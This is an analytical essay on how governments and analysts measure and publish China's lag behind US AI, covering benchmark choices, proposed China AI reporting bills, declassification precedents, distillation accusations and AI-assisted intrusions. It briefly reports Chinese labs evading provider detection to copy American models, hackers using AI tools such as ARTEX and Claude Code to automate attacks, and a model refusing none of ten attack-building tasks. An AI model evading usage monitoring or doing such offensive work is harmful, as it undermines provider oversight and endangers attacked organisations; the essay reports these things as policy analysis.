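Congress also publishes its own reports. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, including accusations that Chinese companies copied American models. The chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They relied on an American AI developer, unnamed in the foreword, which had reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model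 could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months earlier. NIST had also identified the Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

On this evidence the lag in cyber was five months, close to the six months that the chairmen said no longer applied, but anyone could now download a model with the skill in question. The chairmen also relied on a company that competes with Zhipu. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two, both Republicans, used the findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. The committees put some of their material in a classified annex, so readers can't tell whether it would strengthen or weaken the case.

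### Why the stated lags differ

Private analysts and journalists also publish estimates of the lag. The best known are from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, though most people see them second-hand. The financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. The table lists the main figures. For GLM-5.2, the lag is the number of months between the release of the American model it resembled and its own release.

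| Date | Whose figure | Measure | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek, relayed by The Cipher Brief | The company's own account when it released V4 | 3–6 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's test results, as read by CAISI | V4 on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 on benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | Epoch AI, relayed by The Cipher Brief | Many benchmarks combined | About 7 months |
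| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, relayed by Mint | LiveBench, a public benchmark | 3 percent |
| November 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee | Zhipu's newest model, building cyber attacks | About 5 months |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, relayed by Ahmed | Many benchmarks combined | 6–7 months |
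| November 2026 | Ahmed | Overall capability | Up to 9 months |

The choice of tasks explains the largest difference. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results from the same weeks differ by six months on how far the same model, V4, trails American models. Neither side necessarily made a mistake, since CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result. DeepSeek had reported benchmarks on which V4 did well, and CAISI added others, including private ones, on which it did badly. CAISI's margin of error covers little of this uncertainty. It gave V4's score as 800 plus or minus 28. If American scores rose steadily from V4's level to GPT-5.5's over the eight months, they rose by almost 60 points a month, so the margin is worth about two weeks either way, far less than the six-month difference.

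The drop in estimated lag from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2 does not show that China gained two months between April and June, because the results table in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has no test of abstract reasoning. V4 had solved 46 percent of the problems in that field, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5.

Smaller choices in how testers run a model also affect its scores. Z.ai recommends specific instructions for mathematics problems, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without them. CAISI gave the model 21 percent on the Chrome benchmark in its own report and 24 percent in its joint report with UK AISI two weeks later.

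Most of these lags compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, which users can reach only through the company's own service or a partner's. Among open-weight models, the United States is behind, since CAISI thought China's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. The House chairmen complained that America had no open-weight alternative to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest, because outsiders cannot see China's closed models.

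CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their capabilities. The versions that ordinary customers use refuse much of the work it tested, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. A weaker model may therefore be more useful than a stronger one to someone trying to break into a network, if the stronger one refuses to help.

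The eight-month lag can disappear for a company choosing a model on a fixed budget. CAISI looked for American models that were about as capable as V4 and no more expensive per unit of text, and found only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 749, plus or minus 46, which put it about level with V4. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

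The measured lag also depends on whether analysts compare release dates or the dates when training ended. They nearly always use release dates because they seldom know when a laboratory finished training a model. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in June after five months of safety tests. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good model in July and releases it the same month. China is one month behind by release dates and six months behind by training dates. Longer safety testing at American companies therefore makes China look closer than it is. Benchmarks can't show when a training run ended, but an intercept or an informant might, so this is where intelligence agencies could help most.

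A country's lag also depends on when it is measured. It is usually shortest just after one of the country's laboratories releases a model, and grows until the next release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), although the model had not changed.

### Making one gap look small or large

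The same benchmark result can accurately be described as a small gap or a large one. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench and an Anthropic model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3 percent of the higher score. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave the same 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. The gap looks larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost 14 percent more. Bloomberg Intelligence also reported that only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese, which makes China look further behind. In November Ahmed cited a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

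CAISI's formula shows why percentages on a test are so easy to exploit. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 are 460 points apart, which means that the American model's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as good. That ratio is the same for every task in the formula, but the difference in percentage points depends on how hard the tasks are:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.5 solves | DeepSeek V4 solves | Difference in points |
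|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3 |
| Moderate | 90% | 39% | 51 |
| Hard | 50% | 7% | 43 |
| Very hard | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |

A press officer who wanted the gap to look small would choose tasks that both models can do, or that neither can. The gap can also look small by accident, because when models improve but a benchmark stays the same, their scores bunch together near the top, even if the odds ratio between them never changes. This could explain part of the fall from 15 percent to 3 percent that Bloomberg Intelligence found during 2026.

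The formula is a simplification, because a real model's advantage varies by task. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on a set of difficult hacking puzzles V4 solved 32 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. An official could use accurate results from CAISI's report to claim either that China had caught up with America's best model or that its model was less than half as good. Readers of the report can see both results in the same table, but a summary written for a speech might include only one.

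Qian suggests that evaluation results may matter less than people suppose. Evaluations throughout 2026 showed Chinese models behind, but commentators still described China as catching up, partly because they feared an advantage that benchmarks do not capture.

### Proposals to publish more

Members of Congress have written bills that would require a regular report. James Moylan, Eugene Vindman and Bill Huizenga introduced the first, U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), on 21 November 2025. The *China AI Power Report Act* would require the Secretary of Commerce to send two committees an assessment of China's AI within 180 days, followed by a new edition every year for three years. The assessment would cover 16 subjects, including the design and output of Chinese chips, the computing power of the five best-equipped Chinese organisations, the location of data centres,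 smuggled American chips, state funding, humanoid robots and Chinese efforts to stop AI systems from escaping human control.

For each important Chinese model, the department would report its size, training compute and benchmark scores. It would also assess the model's skill at cyber attacks and virology and its ability to speed up AI research, and compare the model with the best American ones. Another clause requires American or allied figures beside the Chinese ones wherever possible. NIEs usually leave out such comparisons, and reviewers faulted *Soviet Military Power* for lacking them.

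The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if the Commerce Department wanted one. The unclassified part would have to state how many AI chips China's leading producers made in the past year, how many they were likely to make in the next, and how far Chinese AI technology had spread abroad. It would not have to cover the capability of the models, so Commerce could put its whole assessment of the lag in the annex and still comply.

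The U.S. Senate version, Jon Husted and Mark Warner's *China AI Power Report Act*, has nearly the same contents as the House bill but different safeguards. The Secretary of State would share responsibility for the report, and the intelligence committees would be among its recipients. Officials would have to draw on existing intelligence products as far as practicable and brief Congress within 90 days of each report, in both classified and unclassified form. Unlike the House bill, the Senate bill makes the three compulsory disclosures subject to the protection of sources and methods. If the only good figure for Huawei's output came from a spy in a chip factory, the House wording would apparently oblige the department to publish it, while the Senate wording would let officials withhold it. They could also use that exception to withhold an embarrassing number.

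Both texts ask the Commerce Department to judge how well American export controls work, although the department runs them. The Senate text adds the State Department, which helps only a little. Neither text gives agencies a place to record disagreements or requires the department to post the report on a public website. But unclassified reports that go to several committees tend to become public, as the Pentagon's does.

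The House bill went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. On 17 June 2026 Moylan offered its provisions again, without the opening statement of purpose, as U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), an amendment to a larger bill. The Senate text dates from the same Congress's second session, which began in January 2026. All three are proposals as their sponsors wrote them, and the department would not have to report unless one of them became law.

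A yearly report would also be slow, since a model that Commerce described in one edition might be several releases old by the next. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), published on 12 June, proposes that the department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, and a report on China's whole AI industry every six months. CNAS also wants the Energy Department to run a separate, classified programme of adversarial testing. CNAS complains that Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by that date, each weeks or months after the model's release and the end of testing.

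CNAS also wants officials to worry less about how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI. It argues that relative rankings make people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own would be dangerous even if an American system were better. This is a good argument for reporting what a model can do, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows how to do it. But an assessment that covered only the dangers of Chinese models would give readers nothing to compare the threat with. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by listing American models' results beside Kimi K3's in a table.

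A fixed deadline would make it harder for officials to time a release to suit a vote or a summit, or to withhold a result, as they apparently did with DeepSeek-R1. It would also limit what testers could report. UK AISI and CAISI spent seven days testing Kimi K3 and ran only a selection of their cyber tests. In three days they could probably say whether a model had passed some obvious danger point, but they could not run the full set of benchmarks from which CAISI calculated its eight-month figure.

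## Does the Ukraine precedent carry over to AI?

The value of faster or fuller reports on foreign AI depends on who would use them and for what. Voters and legislators could use them in arguments about export controls and regulation. Companies could learn what to guard against. A government could also publish an assessment to persuade allies, to expose a breach of an AI agreement, or to show a rival that its work is being monitored.

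The releases before the invasion of Ukraine had four advantages. American and British officials described a specific act, such as an attack or a fake video, and they gave a near date. The invasion would soon prove the main claim right or wrong, and satellite companies could photograph the army in the meantime. Jones expects governments to keep publishing intelligence from time to time but doubts that it will become normal. He thinks it can still influence an opponent in disputes short of war, which would include most disputes about AI. Few uses of an AI assessment would have all four advantages:

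| Use | Specific act | Near date | Event that would settle it | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing voters and legislators | Rarely, since most assessments describe an ability | Only the date of a vote or a licence | Rarely | A chart |
| Warning companies and users | Yes, a method of attack or copying | No, since the danger usually continues | Companies can check their own records | No |
| Persuading allies | Yes for smuggled chips, no for a lag | Rarely | An inspection, for chips | Sometimes |
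| Exposing a breach | Yes | Sometimes | An inspection | Yes, if the breach is a building |
| Showing a rival that somebody is watching | Yes | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, since the rival knows the truth | Unnecessary |

### Who would act on the information?

Legislators already debate Chinese AI without declassified intelligence. In April 2026, Mahmood, who works for a think tank allied with President Donald Trump, told a House committee that Chinese models were about seven months behind (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). His seven-month estimate came from Epoch AI, and his figures on copying came from American AI companies.

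Some members of Congress could get better information privately. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2026 bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence. The analysis would go to the president and the intelligence committees, but not to voters or most of Congress. In 2022, Putin's invasion of Ukraine proved the public warning right. A public version of the export analysis would also be followed soon by an event, but that event would be an American licensing decision, which would not show whether claims about a rival's models were true.

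Public warnings to companies have a mixed record. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite this as evidence that Washington responds too slowly. It also shows that buyers may ignore a public warning when they have no equally cheap alternative. Warnings about AI face another difficulty, because a company can download a Chinese model, adapt it and sell it under a new name, and customers who don't know which model they are using cannot act on a warning about it.

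An estimate of how many months a rival lags is a weak reason for allies to give up sales of chips or chip-making machines. The location of smuggled chips would be a better one, because an ally could send inspectors. A private message would usually be enough to show a rival that it is being watched. The most promising use of declassification is to expose a breach, though this is only possible if there is an agreement to violate. For example, the Pentagon accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty with its Krasnoyarsk radar.

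### A hidden training site

Suppose two governments agree to declare every AI data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts. In March, one publishes satellite photographs and the coordinates of an undeclared site next to a hydroelectric dam in the other country. Its analysts estimate from the electrical equipment that the site can draw 400 megawatts. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is enough for about 200,000 chips. Officials add, citing secret sources, that a training run will start by 1 June.

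This release has all four advantages of the 2022 disclosures, and outsiders could check most of it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the site exists. A commercial satellite photograph of those coordinates has perhaps a 95 percent chance of showing a large building and a power connection if the site exists, and perhaps a 1 percent chance if officials made it up. A photograph showing both would raise the reader's estimate to about 99 percent.

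A photograph of a data center would not show what the chips were computing, so the other government could say that the building housed an ordinary cloud service. Steady heat from the cooling equipment would be a clue, since a large training run keeps chips busy day and night for weeks, but a popular cloud service might do the same. Only inspectors or a source inside could confirm what the chips were being used for.

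The rival might also postpone the training run after reading about it, and then nobody would know whether the June date had been right. The same problem arose with Russia's alleged fake video, which would have left nothing behind if nobody made it. But a 400-megawatt data centre would still be there after a postponement, and so would the breach of the agreement.

### An eight-month lag

If the same government announced only that its rival was eight months behind in AI, there would be no act for anyone to expose or prevent. The gap cannot be photographed, and its size changes whenever a laboratory in either country releases a better model.

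The rival's next model would be a poor test of the government's claim because the measured lag depends so much on the choice of tasks, as it did with DeepSeek V4. Suppose a reader thinks the true lag is equally likely to be four months or the government's figure of eight, and that measurements are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of three months. If the next model measures eight months behind, the odds in favour of the government's figure rise only to about 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71 percent. If it measures six months behind, the odds stay even. If the rival keeps its best model private, outsiders cannot test the claim at all.

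It is also unclear how to respond to an eight-month lag. In February 2022, Americans in Ukraine knew they should leave, and allied governments knew which sanctions to prepare. A senator told of the lag could argue that export controls are working and should stay, or that the lead is large enough to relax them.

Officials could turn the number into a forecast, for example that Laboratory X will release a model by 1 September that solves at least half the tasks in a named test. People could check the forecast much more easily than the number, though it would still describe an ability rather than a misdeed and would cover only models that the laboratory chose to release.

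### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

In 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. This accusation falls between the claims about the hidden site and the lag. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the officials objected to Chinese companies distilling American models covertly and against the terms of use.

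American companies made accusations of copying before the government did, and they gave the public more information. In February Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI, but his memo named no Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. Trump was due in Beijing the next month to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

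Kratsios was much more specific on 22 July, days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. He wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training.

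Anthropic might notice suspicious requests, but it would not normally see a platform inside Moonshot, so that detail may have come from intelligence. The claim about Thailand is most like the Ukraine releases because servers have a physical location and a seller. With an address, Thai officials could check the claim within days.

On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (civilian network security) and the FBI, published the fullest version, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They listed the models each company had copied and the skills it wanted.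 The lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies know this.

The DeepSeek list contains a mistake. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI did not release one of the dozen, GPT-5, until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged records from different periods. The error suggests that nobody checked the list against public release dates, though it does not show that DeepSeek is innocent.

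The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called this the sharpest line in the document. The objection works only if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent building the models that DeepSeek copied. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, which would hardly change the total. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run.

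### How China and outside researchers answered

In April, China's Washington embassy complained of "unjustified suppression" and a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the claims groundless, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Russia also denied planning to invade Ukraine, and the invasion proved that false within weeks, but no comparable event will settle what Moonshot did.

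Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered the July accusation by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since by his account Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. This is a good objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but developers can add examples from another model in the last stage of training, and two weeks might be enough for that. Kratsios could have answered the objection by saying when the copying took place and how much of K3's training data came from Fable.

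Some independent evidence supports him. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. His analysis appears in The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian report on the White House accusation. The finding makes it more likely that K3 learned from Claude's text, but does not show that the text came from Fable 5. Text from earlier Claude models would leave the same trace, and so might the many Claude conversations that people have posted online.

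*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several other researchers who rejected the accusation as political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. In the Ukraine case, governments doubted that Russia would invade, but the Western ones agreed that an invasion would be wrong. By contrast, people disagree about whether distillation is theft even when they accept that it happened. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

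The agencies also claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' work, not a supplement, which is harder to prove than the copying itself. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3 percent of a training set of ten trillion. But a small set of worked answers can teach a model to reason, and Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's early copying involved only a few thousand samples. So outsiders can learn little from the volume of copying about how much it helped. Mahmood concedes that the effect is hard to estimate, but argues that copying would naturally keep China a steady few months behind, while independent innovation would be unlikely to. A steady gap could also come from a steady shortage of chips, or from the time it takes to reproduce published ideas.

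The agencies had written only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying. By November, the House chairmen had written that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", dropping the uncertainty and accusing the government of doing the copying itself.

The September document was more useful as a warning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of copying that the agencies described, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. A cloud company can look for these in its own records without judging how good DeepSeek's engineers are. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting such attacks since February, so they probably learned little. The cloud providers and resellers that pass requests on to them had more to gain, and publication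 was a sensible way to reach so many companies at once.

### The December intrusions

On 4 December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaking into computer systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. American officials cited in the report said the hackers had used ARTEX, an AI tool that automates parts of an attack. According to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, the CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing open-source intelligence, and investigators had not established whether the hackers had taken anything particularly sensitive.

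Three weeks earlier, on 13 November, the FBI had published an alert about ARTEX. The FBI described attackers who gained privileged access in under three hours and reported that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. But it did not connect the tool to the government breaches or accuse China of them. It may have still been investigating, wanted to hide what it knew from the hackers, or doubted the link. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the alert confirms that the tool is dangerous but not who used it against the agencies.

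The use of ARTEX is only weak evidence of Chinese involvement. A Chinese engineer released the tool in the summer to help organisations defend themselves, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, and after that anyone could use it. Microsoft had separately found a China-aligned group using it against hundreds of organisations. That makes the officials' account more plausible, but it does not show that the same group broke into the FBI.

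The ARTEX story looks like the planned leak to *The Washington Post* in December 2021, but that leak came with a declassified document and satellite photographs, and the administration openly repeated the warning within weeks. The FBI and CISA declined to comment on the ARTEX story, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The Chinese embassy called it disinformation, and Trump played it down, saying both countries spy on each other. It is unclear whether anyone with authority had approved the disclosure, and nobody had to defend it under their own name.

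Anthropic had already gone further than these officials. In November 2025 it said publicly, with high confidence, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had let the AI do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers, as Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported. The FBI could answer that question better for the December breaches by publishing technical traces from the affected systems, such as the addresses and files the hackers used. Microsoft and other security companies could then compare these traces with those of groups they already track.

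## What would be lost by publishing?

Publishing the addresses and files that the ARTEX hackers used would show them which ones the FBI had found, and they could then switch to new ones. Most releases of secret intelligence do some harm of this kind. Agencies cite this harm whenever they refuse to publish, but they rarely show outsiders how much harm an earlier release did.

### Losses from past releases

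The best-documented loss came in April 1986, after President Ronald Reagan described Libyan messages on television. On 5 April a bomb had exploded at La Belle, a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, and nine days later American aircraft bombed Libya. Explaining the air strikes, Reagan said that Tripoli had sent orders to its mission in East Berlin on 25 March, according to the text in Smithsonian Magazine's *Ronald Reagan and Moammar Qadhafi*. He also described two later messages, one announcing the attack and one reporting its success. Only a government reading Libya's messages could easily have known all this. On 18 April Tripoli told some of its posts abroad to stop sending messages in cipher.

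Johnson (1999) says in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that the source dried up, "at least temporarily". The book is a secret history written inside the National Security Agency and declassified in 2024. It is better evidence than usual because Johnson was not writing for the public. But it does not show how much of the loss Reagan caused, because a magazine had already hinted on 7 April that Americans were reading Libyan messages, and newspapers soon printed more.

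The speech also appeared to jeopardise a much larger operation, according to a *Washington Post* investigation recounted in Intel Today's *On This Day — President Ronald Reagan announces economic sanctions against Libya* (2024). Libya used cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned, and they had weakened the machines. Iran, another customer, became suspicious and arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992. Yet many customers must have missed or ignored the clue, since the CIA kept the company until 2018.

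India may have learned from American satellite photographs how to conceal preparations for a nuclear test. In December 1995, American officials used pictures of preparations at India's test site to press the Indian government not to test, and it held off. India's tests in May 1998 surprised the CIA because engineers had worked at night and put their equipment back before the satellites passed. American officials later blamed the 1995 pictures for teaching India what to hide, though Indian scientists could have worked out some of this for themselves.

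On 30 August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of an Iranian launch pad where a rocket had exploded the day before. Amateur satellite watchers used the shadows and the viewing angle to identify the American spy satellite that had taken it. They estimated that it could pick out objects about ten centimetres across, compared with about 25 to 30 for the best commercial satellites. No public evidence shows that Iran or anyone else changed their behaviour because of the disclosure. Russia already knew a good deal about such satellites, since a former CIA employee had sold Moscow the manual for an earlier one in 1978. Commercial satellites had also photographed the smoking pad, so Trump could have made his point with one of those pictures.

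Jones argues more generally that every declassified report identifies a person or organisation the United States is spying on, who can then improve their security. The releases before the invasion of Ukraine should have been a severe test of this argument, since they described the plans of Russian leaders and spies. But in October 2022, eight months into the war, American agencies intercepted a message in which Russia's commander in Ukraine discussed the possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The agencies may have lost other sources by then, but they could still listen to some very senior Russians.

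### When the source stayed hidden

A government can sometimes publish a conclusion without exposing the person who helped it reach that conclusion. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador to the United Nations showed the Security Council U-2 photographs of Soviet missile sites. The Soviets already knew about the U-2, so the photographs revealed little about American methods. The ambassador did not mention Oleg Penkovsky, the spy whose stolen missile manuals had helped analysts interpret them. Harrington uses the case to show how officials must weigh a source's life when deciding what to release.

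The secrecy came too late to help Penkovsky. The KGB had been watching him for months and arrested him three days before the meeting, and the Soviets executed him in 1963. The case shows that the photographs were convincing without him, but not that secrecy would have protected him if he had still been free.

In December 1980 Ryszard Kuklinski, an officer on the Polish general staff who was spying for the CIA, reported that Soviet forces would enter Poland on December 8. President Jimmy Carter publicly warned Moscow not to invade. Satellites and intercepts had already picked up Soviet troops preparing, so the warning did not reveal that the CIA had an informant, and Kuklinski went on spying until the CIA smuggled him out in November 1981. The Soviets did not invade. NSA analysts, who were looking only at intercepts, thought Moscow had never given the final order, so it is unclear whether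 Carter's warning prevented anything.

The damage also depends on what the target already assumes. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, American officials played tapes of the pilot's radio conversations. Johnson calls the damage from the tapes "negligible" because pilots know that others can overhear an ordinary radio. He adds that other information about the event, from more sensitive sources, may have done substantial damage.

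This is thin evidence for such an important claim. The agencies write the damage assessments, keep most of them secret and have an interest in more secrecy. They may also have good reason to hide a real loss, because if they announced that a source had gone silent, the rival would know it had found the right leak. Sources also fail when an official changes jobs or a ministry buys new equipment, so a loss soon after a release may be a coincidence. Outsiders have good reason to believe that publication can destroy a source, but they have no good way to estimate how often it does.

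### What secret collection could add about AI

The risk of publishing an assessment of a rival's AI varies widely by subject. This table shows what outsiders can already learn about each one and who might be harmed if a government published more.

| Subject | What open sources show | What secret collection could add | Whom a release could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Export licences, customs records, company accounts | Smuggled chips and true factory output | Resellers, shipping agents, factory staff |
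| Data-centre sites | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, tenders | The tenant and the chips inside | Nobody for the building, but operators' staff for the tenant |
| Training runs | Size and cost, if the laboratory reports them afterwards | Start and end dates, failed runs | Cloud staff and engineers |
| Unreleased models | Hints from earlier models and from employees | Test results and release plans | Anyone with access, or a break-in to the laboratory's network |
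| Algorithmic methods | Papers and the design of open-weight models | Unpublished techniques | A few researchers |
| Military use | Tenders, patents, exercises | Whether a system works and what commanders let it do | Officers, weapons engineers, intercepted test signals |
| Leaders' intentions | Speeches, plans, budgets | Private decisions | A leader's closest staff, or their phones |

Officials can publish some chip figures without risk to anybody, such as the number of chips the Commerce Department has allowed companies to export. By May 2026 the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, though none had been delivered, according to The Cipher Brief. Publishing a count of smuggled chips can be riskier, because if an agency got the number from one reseller's stock list, that reseller's customers might recognise it.

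Publishing intelligence can expose its source when few people had access to the information. Satellite pictures can show that a data centre draws 400 megawatts, so publishing that figure gives a rival little reason to ask how anyone got it. If the government adds that Laboratory X has rented the whole site for six months, the rival will look for someone who has seen the contract. The date a training run ended would improve estimates of China's lag, but publishing it carries the same risk because only people close to the run would know it.

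Outsiders know least about unreleased models, and might most want a government's help in learning about them. If an agency learned about one by breaking into a laboratory's network, publishing the fact could lead the laboratory to rebuild the network, and the agency would lose everything else it was collecting there. That loss could be much greater than the value of the published fact, which would not last long because laboratories often release their models within months.

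Algorithmic methods pose a different problem because the information is itself useful to other developers. Chinese laboratories have published many of their methods alongside their open-weight models, but if one kept a technique secret and an American report described it, every other developer could try it. Even revealing only that the technique worked would save others some failed experiments. The United States revealed similar information about its own work in August 1945, when it published the Smyth report on how it had built the atomic bomb. The report left out the engineering details but told Soviet physicists which approaches had succeeded.

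Open sources are better at showing that a military AI system exists than how good it is. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models to modernise its health care, which reveals little about its weapons. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whoever has better operational data and connects the models to command systems faster. Analysts would need inside information to judge that. If their government then published, for example, that a Chinese drone often misidentified vehicles in fog, Chinese engineers would know what to fix.

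Leaders' intentions are the hardest thing for the public to judge without help. Harrington observes that open sources often provide plenty of evidence about capabilities but little about intentions, and that American disclosures in early 2022 helped fill that gap. For AI, the equivalent might be a leader's private decision to break an agreement on training limits, which perhaps five people would have heard.

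### A building and a dozen researchers

Suppose Laboratory X employs 1,000 people and one of them is an American spy. The United States reveals that the laboratory has found a way to train models with 40 percent less compute, which only 12 researchers knew. If the security staff are sure that a person leaked it, and have no other clues, the chance that any one of the 12 is the spy rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12. Two months later the United States publishes the date of a secret training run, which 30 people knew. Only two people knew both facts. Officials might have judged each release safe on its own, but together they narrow the suspects to two.

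The laboratory could also set a trap by telling each of the 12 researchers a slightly different number, from 35 to 46 percent, and waiting to see which number became public. If the source were an intercept, the trap would show which phone or computer to replace.

Thousands of builders, drivers and neighbours know about a large data centre, and anyone can buy a photograph of it, so a release about the building tells the rival's security staff almost nothing about who is spying on them. The exception is a site that nobody would have thought to photograph. If an informant gave analysts the address of one warehouse among thousands, the rival may wonder how they found it, even if the published picture came from a commercial satellite.

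### Blind spots and false signals

A rival can also learn from what the agencies do not know. The hypothetical judgment about Laboratory X rested on two independent sources who had described the training run but had not seen test results. If officials published that detail, the laboratory would know to look for two leaks among the people who knew about the run. It would also learn that its test results were probably still secret.

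A wrong number is just as informative. If Laboratory X has 100,000 chips and a published American estimate is 60,000, the laboratory may conclude that the 40,000 at its second site have gone unnoticed and send its next shipment there.

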